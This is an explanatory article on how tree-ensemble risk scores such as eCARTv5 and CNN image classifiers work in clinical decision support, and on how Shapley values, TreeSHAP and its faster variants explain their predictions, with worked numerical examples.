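# Explaining tree ensembles and convolutional neural networks in clinical decision support

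## The models, and what an explanation of them should do

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the late 1950s, when such systems applied rules that people had written. Many newer systems learn from past cases instead. A training algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

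In clinical decision support, risk scores based on a patient's record often come from tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Software that analyzes medical images has mostly used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over an image. Clinicians cannot work out how either kind of model reaches its output by reading the model, so developers attach explanations to the output, such as a ranking of the patient's variables or a heat map laid over the X-ray.

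### A risk score on the ward

eCARTv5, a product of the company AgileMD, estimates whether an adult on an ordinary hospital ward will die or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe how they built it. The model takes 97 inputs, among them age, vital signs, laboratory values, the time of day, nurses' assessments and recent trends. The team trained it on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals. They cut each stay into eight-hour blocks and used the data at the start of a block to predict what happened within it. Tree methods can do badly when the outcome is rare, so the team thinned out the uneventful cases until half of the training data ended in deterioration.

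On the ward, a newly documented vital sign triggers a new score. According to the manufacturer's summary for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the nurse then sees a number from 0 to 100, the odds of deterioration in the next 24 hours, and a yellow or red risk category, with default thresholds at 93 and 97. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) model card, *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, also lists the score's trend and unspecified "contextual information".

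AgileMD scales the score by specificity, the share of observations not followed by deterioration that fall below a given threshold. A score of 93 is therefore higher than about 93% of the scores that were not followed by deterioration, but it is easy to misread as a 93% risk. When Churpek and colleagues tested the model on 1.77 million earlier admissions to 21 other hospitals, 9.0% of the scores at or above 93 preceded death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The same threshold identified 51.8% of the observations that preceded either outcome within that time. At a threshold of 97, the figures were 14.2% and 38.6%.

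eCARTv5 still does better than the older tools. On the usual measure of how well a score separates the two groups (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), it reached 0.834, against 0.766 for the National Early Warning Score, a points system. But a nurse who knows that about ten in eleven scores above the first threshold are false alarms has good reason to ask what produced a particular score. The first limitation Churpek and colleagues list in their study is that such models are hard to interpret, and clinicians need to know which variables are driving an individual patient's risk.

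### From one tree to a thousand

A single decision tree is easy to follow. In a small invented example for a hospital ward, the first node compares the patient's highest respiratory rate in the past day with a cut-off of 24 breaths a minute. Patients above the cut-off go on to a second node, which compares the oxygen they are receiving with a cut-off of 40%. Patients above both cut-offs end in a leaf. If 30 of the 200 training patients in that leaf deteriorated, the tree predicts a 15% risk of deterioration for every new patient who reaches it.

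At each node, the training algorithm tries the available variables and cut-offs and keeps the split that leaves the purest groups. One common measure of purity is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of patients in the node who deteriorated. A node with p = 0.5 has an impurity of 0.5. Splitting it into two equal groups with p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 lowers the average impurity to 0.32.

A single large tree is unstable, because a slightly different set of patients can change the first split and therefore the rest of the tree. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the predictions of many trees. It grows each tree on a random resample of the patients and considers only a random subset of the variables at each node. Errors that the trees do not share tend to cancel in the average. An earlier version of eCART was a random forest with thousands of trees, according to *Comparison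 of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection*.

Gradient boosting, the method behind eCARTv5, adds trees one after another. The model keeps a running total F for each patient, on the log-odds scale, and converts it to a probability:

F(x) = F₀ + ν·h₁(x) + ν·h₂(x) + … + ν·h_M(x),  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F))

Here each h is a small tree and ν is a small constant, often around 0.1, that limits the effect of any one tree. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors of the current total. Suppose the current total gives a patient a probability of 0.30 and the patient deteriorated, so the error is 0.70. If the next tree puts this patient in a leaf with the value 2.0, the total rises by 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2 and the probability becomes 0.34.

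Nobody can read the combined model, even though every part of it is a short list of comparisons. This is partly because of its size. A thousand trees, each four comparisons deep, make 4,000 comparisons for one patient. But checking them all would still not explain the prediction. Respiratory rate, for example, may appear in hundreds of the trees, with a different cut-off in each and often below a node that tests something else. The change in risk when the rate goes from 22 to 26 then depends on the patient's other values, and can't be read from any single place in the model. Boosted trees are even harder to interpret than averaged ones. Each tree in a forest predicts a risk, whereas the leaves of the four-hundredth boosted tree hold corrections to the sum of the previous 399 and can't be interpreted on their own.

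### From pixels to a label

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values, and a convolutional filter is a much smaller grid of weights, say three by three. The software lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds the nine products and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it moves the filter along and repeats. A filter with −1, 0, 1 in each row gives 3 × (200 − 20) = 540 on a patch where the brightness jumps from 20 on the left to 200 on the right, and zero on a uniform patch. The new grid, called a feature map, therefore has high values along edges that run in one direction, such as a border of the heart.

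A CNN has many filters in each layer, and training sets their weights. Each later layer applies its filters to the previous layer's feature maps, usually after the network has replaced negative values with zero. The maps shrink through the network, so one cell in a late layer depends on a large part of the X-ray and can respond to a texture or a shape. DenseNet-121, a common design, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells.

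In its last step, a network of this design averages each final map into one number, multiplies that number by a weight specific to the label (pneumonia, for instance), adds up the products, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with the same formula that boosting uses. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how applying the same weights to the maps before averaging produces a heat map for the label. What the final maps respond to is harder to explain. Unlike the heart rate or lactate values that a tree ensemble uses, a CNN's intermediate quantities have no names, and DenseNet-121 computes them with about seven million weights.

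Developers often train several networks for the same task, each from different random starting weights or on a different part of the data, and average their outputs. If five networks score an X-ray 0.62, 0.71, 0.58, 0.80 and 0.69 for pneumonia, the ensemble's prediction is 0.68. The average is usually more accurate than a single network's output, but it is harder to explain. All the trees in a forest share one list of variables, whereas feature map 17 in one network has no counterpart in the next. Two networks can also reach similar scores from different parts of the X-ray.

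### How common these models still are

Nobody can give an exact count of devices by model type, because manufacturers often do not publish what kind of model they use. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, 76.2% of them in radiology, but the list does not record model type. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues) reviews the public summaries of 1,016 authorised devices and finds that 55.8% named machine learning, deep learning or CNNs. The rest used generic AI terms or gave no detail.

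Tree ensembles that work from patient records appear to be rare among authorised products. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,016 authorisations. These covered 736 distinct devices, only three of which used electronic health records, according to *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The FDA notes that its list of authorised AI devices is not exhaustive, and the list records authorisations rather than use, so it is a poor guide to how many hospitals run a tree-based score.

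*Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery*, a January 2026 review, describes CNNs as the dominant architecture for medical images and for waveforms such as the electrocardiogram. The main alternative is the transformer, a network that computes how much each part of the input should influence every other part. Many foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, are transformers. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) identified 14 of more than 1,500 cleared devices as having ties to these newer designs as of May 2026.

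That tally could be too high or too low. Only two of the 14 public summaries use the term "foundation model", and Innolitics inferred eight of the cases from press releases, research papers or the breadth of what the product does. By Innolitics' own account, one of those eight, Paige Prostate, runs on an older design. But the tally could also miss some devices, because manufacturers have a reason to describe a new architecture in familiar words. They bring most devices to market by showing that they resemble an earlier one. An existing product can also switch architectures. qXR-Detect, which marks suspicious regions on a second copy of a chest X-ray, had a CNN at its core until the version that the FDA cleared in January 2026, which uses a transformer instead.

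Research shows the same pattern, and may indicate what products will look like in a few years. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* reports that, of 127 studies of oral cancer photographs, 90.6% used CNNs and 19.7% used transformers, with some using both. Most of the transformer studies date from 2024 onwards.

### What makes an explanation good

Churpek and colleagues ranked eCARTv5's inputs by how much the splits on each one improved the model. The highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours came first, followed by delivered oxygen, the lowest systolic blood pressure and the heart rate. This ranking is a global explanation, meaning that it describes the whole model. It does little to help a nurse understand why one patient scored 95, since that score may be due mostly to lactate, an input far down the ranking. A local explanation, which covers a single prediction,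 has to start from that patient's own values. Shapley values do this for clinical variables, and heat maps do it for pixels.

All of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that software computes them after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is a model that is readable by design, such as a short decision tree or a logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a fixed weight. eCARTv2, the predecessor of eCARTv5, was a logistic regression and scored 0.775, while the new model scored 0.834. Churpek and colleagues say that the gain may come from boosting, the added trends, more recent data, or some mix of these, so it is not necessarily all due to giving up a readable model.

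A post hoc explanation is a separate calculation about how the model reached its output, and it can be wrong. Faithfulness is how far the explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how far it agrees with what a clinician would expect, whether or not the model used it. An explanation can easily have one without the other. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues showed that a network trained to detect pneumonia had relied on marks peculiar to the hospital that took the X-ray. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites this case among the dangers of unexplained models. Suppose such a network gives an X-ray a score of 0.80 for pneumonia, and the heat map highlights a hazy patch in the right lower lung. A radiologist would find this plausible. But if covering the patch lowers the score only to 0.78, while covering the metal marker in the corner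 lowers it to 0.35, the heat map is unfaithful.

An explanation can also seem wrong to clinicians but be faithful to the model, and such an explanation can be more useful. Clinicians' approval is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a risk model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk because patients with asthma had received more aggressive care. An explanation that listed asthma as protective would seem absurd to any chest physician, but it would describe the model correctly and give the hospital a reason not to use it.

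Stability is how little an explanation changes when developers retrain the model or when the input changes slightly. It is a practical concern for tree ensembles, because one extra breath a minute can move a patient across many cut-offs at once. Stability is not enough by itself, since a program that highlighted the same patch of lung on every X-ray would be perfectly stable. Instability is also not always a flaw in the explanation, because two training runs can produce equally accurate models that rely on different variables, and faithful explanations of those models should differ.

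An explanation is useful to clinicians if it improves their decisions, and only studies of clinicians doing realistic tasks can show that. Tests without people can measure faithfulness and stability, but not usefulness. The 31 studies that Gambetti and colleagues surveyed typically included fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised trust and diagnostic confidence, but often raised mental effort too. More trust is of doubtful benefit for a score like eCARTv5, because most readings above the threshold are not followed by deterioration. If an explanation made every such reading more convincing, nurses would make more unnecessary bedside visits. A useful explanation would help them judge which patient to see first.

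## Shapley values for tree ensembles

Respiratory rate ranked first among eCARTv5's inputs by a score called gain. Every split in a tree lowers the model's error on the training data, and a variable's gain is the sum of these reductions over all the splits that use it. A cruder score, the split count, is the number of those splits. To compute permutation importance, the analyst shuffles one variable, such as lactate, among the test patients and measures how much the model's error rises.

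All three scores are global. Shapley values have become the usual local explanation for tree ensembles, and they also avoid a fault in gain that can rank variables incorrectly.

### How gain can rank variables wrongly

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) demonstrates the fault with two small trees that predict a score from fever and cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. In tree A, patients with both symptoms score 80 and everyone else scores 0. Tree B adds 10 points for a cough, so patients with both symptoms score 90 and those with only a cough score 10. Cough has more effect in tree B than in tree A, and more effect than fever within tree B.

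Gain measures how much a feature's splits reduce the model's error, starting from a model that gives everyone the average score. In tree A the average is 20 and the mean squared error is 1,200. Tree A splits on fever first, which lowers the error to 800, and then on cough, which lowers it to zero, so fever gets a gain of 400 and cough gets 800. Tree B starts from an error of 1,425. It splits on cough first, which lowers the error to 800, and then on fever, which lowers it to zero, so cough gets 625 and fever gets 800. Cough has a larger effect in tree B than in tree A, but its gain is lower and it ranks below fever.

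| Score | Tree A: fever | Tree A: cough | Tree B: fever | Tree B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation (average rise in squared error) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Average size of the Shapley value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

The order of the splits causes the problem. In both trees, most of the effect appears only when a patient has both symptoms, and gain credits more of that effect to whichever symptom the tree tests last. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found that permutation importance does not have this fault.

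The fault should be milder in a large ensemble, whose trees test the variables in many different orders. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) notes that gain behaves well in the limit of infinitely many completely random trees. In practice, training algorithms build a limited number of trees and pick the best available split each time, which biases the score. Gain alone cannot establish that eCARTv5's ranking is right, though it may well be.

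### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. For a risk score, the members are the patient's variables and the earnings are the prediction. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the family of methods that apply the rule this way.

Let v(S) be the prediction that uses only the variables in a set S and treats the rest as missing. If the model has M variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

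φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out variable i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in the prediction when variable i is added to S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders of the variables in which exactly the members of S come before i. The result is the average change in the prediction from adding variable i, taken over every order of adding the variables one by one.

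Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the base, which is the prediction with every variable missing. Two variables that always change the prediction by the same amount must get equal values. A variable that never changes the prediction must get zero. If one model is the sum of two others, its values must be the sums of theirs (additivity). Lundberg and his co-authors use different conditions that lead to the same formula. One is consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a variable adds at least as much to every set as before, the variable's value must not fall. Gain breaks this condition in the fever and cough trees.

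Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline why no other rule works. One can write any v as a sum of bonuses, each of which applies only when every variable in a particular group is present. Variables outside the group don't affect its bonus, so they get none of it, and those inside are interchangeable, so they must share it equally. A variable's Shapley value is the sum of its shares.

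Equal sharing also seems to match most people's intuition. In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues showed tree A to 34 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, told them that a patient with both symptoms had a risk of 80 against an average of 20, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between fever and cough. The most common answer was 30 each, which is what the Shapley formula gives. This supports the plausibility of equal sharing only for a very simple tree, and the participants were not chosen for any expertise.

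The four conditions do not determine v(S). Someone has to decide what a model predicts for a patient whose pressure is "missing", and Sarpong and Commey argue that this decision often matters more than any other. TreeSHAP, the algorithm that computes Shapley values for trees, offers two ways to make this prediction.

### Missing variables in a tree

A hypothetical tree with two splits, trained on 100 patients, is small enough to work through by hand. The first split is on lactate, and the 60 patients with a lactate of 2 mmol/L or less have a risk of 0.05. The other 40 are split by systolic blood pressure. The 10 with a pressure under 100 mmHg have a risk of 0.60, and the remaining 30 have a risk of 0.20. For a new patient with a lactate of 4 mmol/L and a systolic pressure of 90 mmHg, the tree predicts a risk of 0.60.

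The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP handles missing variables by using the number of training patients who reached each node. At a split on a known variable, it follows the branch that matches the patient. At a split on a missing variable, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients at that split who took it. It then multiplies each leaf's risk by the product of the weights along the path to that leaf and adds up the results.

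If both variables are missing, the tree predicts the average risk, 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.15. If only lactate is known, the patient goes right at the first split. The pressure split then sends a quarter of the weight to the 0.60 leaf and three quarters to the 0.20 leaf, which gives 0.30. If only pressure is known, 60% of the weight goes to the 0.05 leaf. The other 40% reaches the pressure split, where the patient's pressure of 90 sends all of it to the 0.60 leaf, which gives a total of 0.27.

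The two variables can be added in either order. Lactate raises the prediction from 0.15 to 0.30 if it comes first, and from 0.27 to 0.60 if it comes second. These increases, 0.15 and 0.33, average 0.24. Pressure adds 0.12 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, for an average of 0.21. The explanation is therefore a base of 0.15, plus 0.24 for lactate and 0.21 for pressure, which makes 0.60.

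An older method by the programmer Ando Saabas considers features only in the order the tree tests them. For this patient, it would assign 0.15 to lactate and 0.30 to pressure, because the tree tests pressure last. The method has the same fault as gain, for the same reason.

### From every subset to a single pass

Two variables have four subsets, but eCARTv5's 97 inputs have about 1.6 × 10²⁹, too many to evaluate one at a time. TreeSHAP computes exactly the same Shapley values as evaluating every subset would, without listing them.

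TreeSHAP can compute Shapley values without evaluating every possible set of variables because each leaf depends only on the variables tested on the path to it. In a tree four levels deep, that is at most four variables, however many the model has. The weights in the Shapley formula also depend only on a set's size, not on which variables it contains, so the algorithm keeps one running total for each set size as it moves down the tree. At a leaf, it removes each variable on the path from these totals in turn to find how much difference that variable makes.

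For the 0.60 leaf, the first split sends 0.4 of the weight towards the leaf if lactate is missing and all of it if lactate is known, a difference of 0.6. The pressure split then passes on a quarter of the weight if pressure is missing and all of it if pressure is known. The two cases count equally, so their average is 0.625. Lactate's credit from this leaf is therefore 0.6 × 0.625 × 0.60 = 0.225. The 0.20 leaf adds 0.045 and the 0.05 leaf subtracts 0.03, so lactate's total is again 0.24.

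TreeSHAP's running time grows as T × L × D² for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. Going through every set of the M variables would take time that grows as T × L × M × 2ᴹ. A model that Lundberg and colleagues built in 2019 had 6,765 trees of depth four and 79 variables. TreeSHAP needs at most about 1.7 million basic steps for each patient, whereas 79 variables form more than 10²³ sets. In the 2018 tests, TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain an ensemble of 1,000 trees with a depth of 10 and 100 variables.

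Because Shapley values are additive, TreeSHAP can compute them for each tree separately. Lactate's Shapley value in a boosted model is the sum of its values in the individual trees, and in a random forest it is their average. If lactate's value is 0.24 in one tree and 0.10 in another, its value in a forest of those two trees is 0.17.

### Comparison with a reference patient

The background version of TreeSHAP replaces missing values with those of a real or typical patient. Suppose this reference patient has a lactate of 1 and a pressure of 120, and the tree predicts a risk of 0.05. The algorithm then runs the tree on mixtures of the two patients' values.

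| Values taken from the new patient | Path-dependent prediction | Prediction with the reference patient's values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Lactate only | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pressure only | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Lactate now adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Pressure adds nothing if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.55, which is the rise from 0.05 to 0.60.

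Both explanations are correct, but they use different comparisons. The path-dependent values explain why this patient's risk is 0.45 above the average for the training patients. The values against the reference patient explain why this patient's risk is 0.55 above that of one stable patient. Lactate gets more credit in the second comparison because the tree tests pressure only when lactate is above 2, so low pressure alone would not change the stable patient's risk. To interpret "lactate +0.35" on a chart, the reader needs to know which comparison it uses.

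In practice, analysts average the values over many reference patients; Lundberg and colleagues used 200. The result can differ from the path-dependent one even when the reference group is the whole training set. Suppose 5 of the 60 patients with low lactate also have a pressure under 100, so that 15 of all 100 patients do. With only lactate known, the prediction becomes 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.26. The path-dependent version gave 0.30 because it took pressures only from the 40 patients who reached the pressure split. The Shapley values are now 0.22 for lactate and 0.23 for pressure, so pressure ranks above lactate instead of below it.

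In the path-dependent version, two trees that make identical predictions can also get different explanations. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, although their own algorithm computes path-dependent values. For example, a tree that tests pressure first could give each of the same 100 patients the same risk as the earlier tree did. Its path-dependent values would be 0.15 for lactate and 0.30 for pressure, while the background values would stay at 0.22 and 0.23. Consistency is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it holds for a given v, and the path-dependent v changes with the layout of the tree.

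*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) calls the background version the most accurate for this reason. It is more accurate for finding what the model would predict if one value changed and the others stayed the same. But it feeds the model inputs that combine values from different patients, and some of these combinations may be unrealistic when variables are correlated. The path-dependent version needs no background data and is still more widely used.

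### Probability and log-odds

The values in the example are all probabilities, as they are for a random forest. For a boosted model, TreeSHAP's exact values are in log-odds. A contribution of +1.0 in log-odds raises a 5% risk to 12.5% and a 50% risk to 73%, so its effect in percentage points depends on the starting risk.

The scale can also change how much credit each variable gets. If the leaves of the example tree held log-odds (−2.94, −1.39 and 0.41 for the same three risks), the path-dependent values would be 1.61 for lactate and 0.94 for pressure. Lactate's share of the total would be 63%, compared with 53% on the probability scale. The base would be −2.14, which converts to a risk of 10.5%, whereas the average risk is 15%.

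No simple conversion turns exact log-odds values into exact probability values. Lundberg and colleagues work around this by comparing the patient with one reference patient at a time and rescaling the log-odds values so that they add up to the difference in probability. For the stable reference patient, this gives the correct total of 0.55 but only approximates how it is divided, with 0.40 for lactate and 0.15 for pressure instead of the exact 0.35 and 0.20. eCARTv5 would add another complication, because the nurse sees a score scaled by specificity, not a probability or log-odds.

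### Interactions and global summaries

A Shapley value combines a variable's own effect with its effect in combination with other variables. SHAP interaction values separate the two. For each pair of variables, the algorithm calculates how much the effect of one changes when the other is present, averages this change over subsets of the remaining variables, and splits the result equally between the pair.

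In the lactate example, using path-dependent predictions, the interaction is 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.27 + 0.15 = 0.18. Each variable gets 0.09 of it, which leaves 0.15 for lactate alone and 0.12 for pressure alone. Against the stable reference patient, the interaction is 0.40 and pressure alone has no effect. A clinician who saw only "pressure +0.20" would not know that the whole effect depends on the high lactate. However, 97 inputs form 4,656 pairs, so interaction values suit developers better than a bedside display.

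Local values can also produce a global ranking, usually by averaging each variable's absolute Shapley value over many patients. In simulations by Lundberg and colleagues with strong three-way interactions, such rankings recovered more of the variables that truly mattered than gain or permutation did. But an average does not show how an effect is distributed across patients. A variable that shifts every prediction by 0.02 ranks level with one that shifts the prediction for one patient in 100 by 2.0 and the rest not at all, although the second may be the one a doctor most needs to know about. SHAP summary plots show this difference by drawing one dot per patient for each variable, so rare, large effects appear as a long tail.

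### The medical demonstrations of 2019

In a 2020 journal article, Lundberg and colleagues tried these tools on three medical datasets. All three models used gradient boosting.

The first model was trained to predict deaths up to 1992 among 14,407 people whom a US national survey had examined between 1971 and 1974. Age had the largest effect on the predictions. Being male raised the log of the death rate by about 0.6, roughly as much as seven extra years of age. Blood protein ranked low overall but had a very large effect for a few people. A systolic pressure of 180 added 0.2 to 0.6 to the log, which multiplies the death rate by 1.2 to 1.8, and the effect was greater in younger people. A simple points score that gives blood pressure a single weight would miss this difference between ages.

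The second model predicted whether patients with chronic kidney disease would reach kidney failure within four years, from 333 variables recorded at 10,745 visits. The interaction values showed that a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea was also high. The team took this as evidence that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function. The evidence is weak because the values describe how the model combines two measurements, not what happens in the kidney.

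The third demonstration is the most convincing, because the team could check the explanations against known events. The model predicted how long 147,000 hospital procedures would take. The team trained it on one year of data, ran it on the following three, and used Shapley values to divide the model's error, instead of its prediction, among the variables. A positive value means that a variable makes predictions worse. Two thirds of the way through the data, the team deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall error showed no visible change, but the value for room 6 jumped at once.

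In this simulation on past data, the same plots also revealed two real problems that nobody had introduced deliberately. For a time, a broken link in the record system had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures at one hospital. A variable marking a treatment for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, also gradually went from improving the model's predictions to making them worse. The hospital had adopted newer catheters and changed its staffing, and the procedure had become shorter.

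The team also argued that a readable model is not always more informative. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and made the effect of body mass index increasingly nonlinear. As they did, a logistic regression gave more weight to unrelated variables to compensate, while the boosted trees used only the two that mattered. A doctor who read the regression's weights correctly would still have wrongly concluded that the unrelated variables affected the patients' outcomes.

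None of these demonstrations tested whether an explanation helped a clinician. Doctors already knew many of the patterns, such as the rise in risk at a systolic pressure between 120 and 140.

### Faster exact algorithms

TreeSHAP was already fast enough in 2018 to explain one patient at a time. Speed matters more when a hospital wants to explain years of admissions, compute interactions, or compare each patient with a large background dataset. The original algorithm for these comparisons takes time proportional to the number of patients being explained multiplied by the number in the background dataset. The standard software package, shap, has therefore used only the first 100 rows of any background dataset by default.

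WOODELF, Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, avoids comparing every new patient with every reference patient. For each leaf, it uses a string of ones and zeros to record which splits on the path each reference patient satisfies. Reference patients with the same string have the same effect on the explanation, so the algorithm only has to count them. For the 0.60 leaf in the lactate tree, all 100 reference patients reduce to four counts (10, 30, 5 and 55), and five million would also reduce to four. WOODELF then computes the contribution for each possible string once and looks up the result for every new patient.

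Nadel and Wettenstein timed it on a network-security dataset with about 3 million rows to explain, 4.9 million background rows and 127 variables. The model had 100 trees of depth six.

| Task | shap package | Best earlier method on an ordinary processor | WOODELF, ordinary processor | WOODELF, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent values | 51 minutes | 373 seconds | 96 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
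| Background values | 8 years (estimate) | 44 minutes | 162 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Path-dependent interactions | 8 days (estimate) | 221 minutes (estimate) | 193 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Background interactions | Not available | 105 minutes (estimate) | 262 seconds | 19 seconds |

A fairer comparison than the eight years is the 44 minutes taken by PLTreeSHAP, a 2023 method that had already removed the multiplication. On a smaller dataset, an existing program for graphics processors was faster than WOODELF, computing path-dependent values in 0.9 seconds compared with 3.3.

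WOODELF scales poorly to deep trees because part of its work grows as 3ᴰ, where D is the depth. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced this to roughly 2ᴰ, which at depth 15 lowers the factor from 14 million to tens of thousands. The new version was 33 times faster than the best earlier method at depth 12 and 162 times faster at depth 15. With 50 GB of memory, it handled trees up to depth 21, while the original failed beyond depth 15.

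Quadrature-TreeSHAP, from May 2026, speeds up the path-dependent version. It includes each of the other variables with probability p, computes the average effect of adding the variable in question, and then averages that effect over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the lactate tree, lactate adds 0.15 without pressure and 0.33 with it, so its average effect is 0.15 + 0.18p. Averaging this over p gives 0.24, the same Shapley value as before. In a larger tree the effect is a longer polynomial in p, but a standard technique for computing such averages needs the polynomial's value at only a few points. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points were enough to match the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

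On 12 test models, their program computed Shapley values between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. For one model of 1,000 trees with a depth of 16, the time to explain 1,000 people fell from 7.8 seconds to 1.3. The speed-ups were larger for interaction values, at 3.8 to 58 times, although on graphics processors the older program was faster in three of the eleven comparisons. The developers of XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, have merged the version for ordinary processors into their code.

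The tests also showed that in trees deeper than 32 levels, TreeSHAP's rounding errors grew until its values no longer added up to the prediction, while the new method stayed accurate. The medical models of 2019 were much shallower, with depths of 4, 5 and 10.

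## Why rankings of clinical variables shift and are misread

TreeSHAP values describe one trained model. Retraining with a new random seed can change the ranking of the variables while barely changing the predictions, usually because many clinical variables are correlated and a model can use one in place of another.

### Two blood measurements with the same information

Haemoglobin concentration and haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells occupy, both fall in anaemia. A haemoglobin of 7 g/dL usually goes with a haematocrit of about 21%. Suppose a quarter of the patients on a ward have low values of both and a 25% risk of deterioration, while the rest have normal values of both and a 5% risk. The average risk is then 10%.

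A tree that splits only on haemoglobin makes the same predictions for these patients as a tree that splits only on haematocrit, but their explanations differ. For an anaemic patient, haemoglobin gets +0.15 and haematocrit gets zero in the first tree, and the values are swapped in the second. A forest with equal numbers of both trees gives each variable +0.075, and all three explanations are faithful to their own models.

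Conditional SHAP, a variant that replaces missing values with those of patients who match on the known ones, splits the credit between haemoglobin and haematocrit even for a single tree. This patient's haematocrit implies that the haemoglobin is low, so each variable gets 0.075, although the haemoglobin tree never uses haematocrit.

Background SHAP never credits a variable the model doesn't use, but it creates unrealistic patients that can distort the explanation. For example, a tree might split first on haemoglobin and predict 0.05 if it is normal. If haemoglobin is low, the tree splits on haematocrit and predicts 0.25 if that is low too. The leaf for low haemoglobin with normal haematocrit contains 20 training patients, all with laboratory errors, and predicts 0.65 because 13 of them deteriorated.

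Suppose a patient has a haemoglobin of 7 and a haematocrit of 21%, and the healthy reference patient has 15 and 45%. Background SHAP has to run the tree on a haemoglobin of 7 with a haematocrit of 45%, which gives 0.65. Haemoglobin therefore adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.40. Haematocrit adds nothing if it comes first and −0.40 if it comes second, so its value is −0.20. On the chart, a low haematocrit would seem to protect the patient. Path-dependent SHAP would largely avoid this, because it gives little weight to a leaf that few training patients reached.

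*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity to unrealistic inputs and vulnerability to manipulation among the standard criticisms of SHAP. Manipulation can exploit the sensitivity. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real records but applied a harmless rule to the artificial records that explanation software generates, so the explanations often pointed to the harmless rule.

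### How boosting comes to favour one variable

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that training trees in sequence can give one variable in a correlated group most of the credit. Suppose a tiny difference in the training sample makes the first tree split on haemoglobin rather than haematocrit, which is correlated with it. That split removes part of the signal they share, so both become less useful to the second tree. According to the hypothesis, haemoglobin remains slightly better at predicting the remaining errors, and this advantage grows over hundreds of trees. With another seed, the first tree might have split on haematocrit, which would then have gained the same advantage.

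The weakest part of this account is the claim that a variable gets a slight edge from being used first. In the paper's worked example, the target depends on only one of two variables, which have a correlation of 0.9. After the first step, that variable reduces the remaining error 1.23 times as much as the other. But the ratio was the same before the first step, so being used first did not increase the variable's advantage.

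If both variables matter equally, simple linear boosting even favours the one it has not used. Each variable starts with a covariance of 0.95 with the target. A first step on haemoglobin, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers this to 0.855 for haemoglobin and 0.865 for haematocrit, so the next step uses haematocrit. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this alternation and attribute the bias in real models to cut-offs, nested splits and the random subset of variables available to each tree, so experiments are needed to show whether this bias exists.

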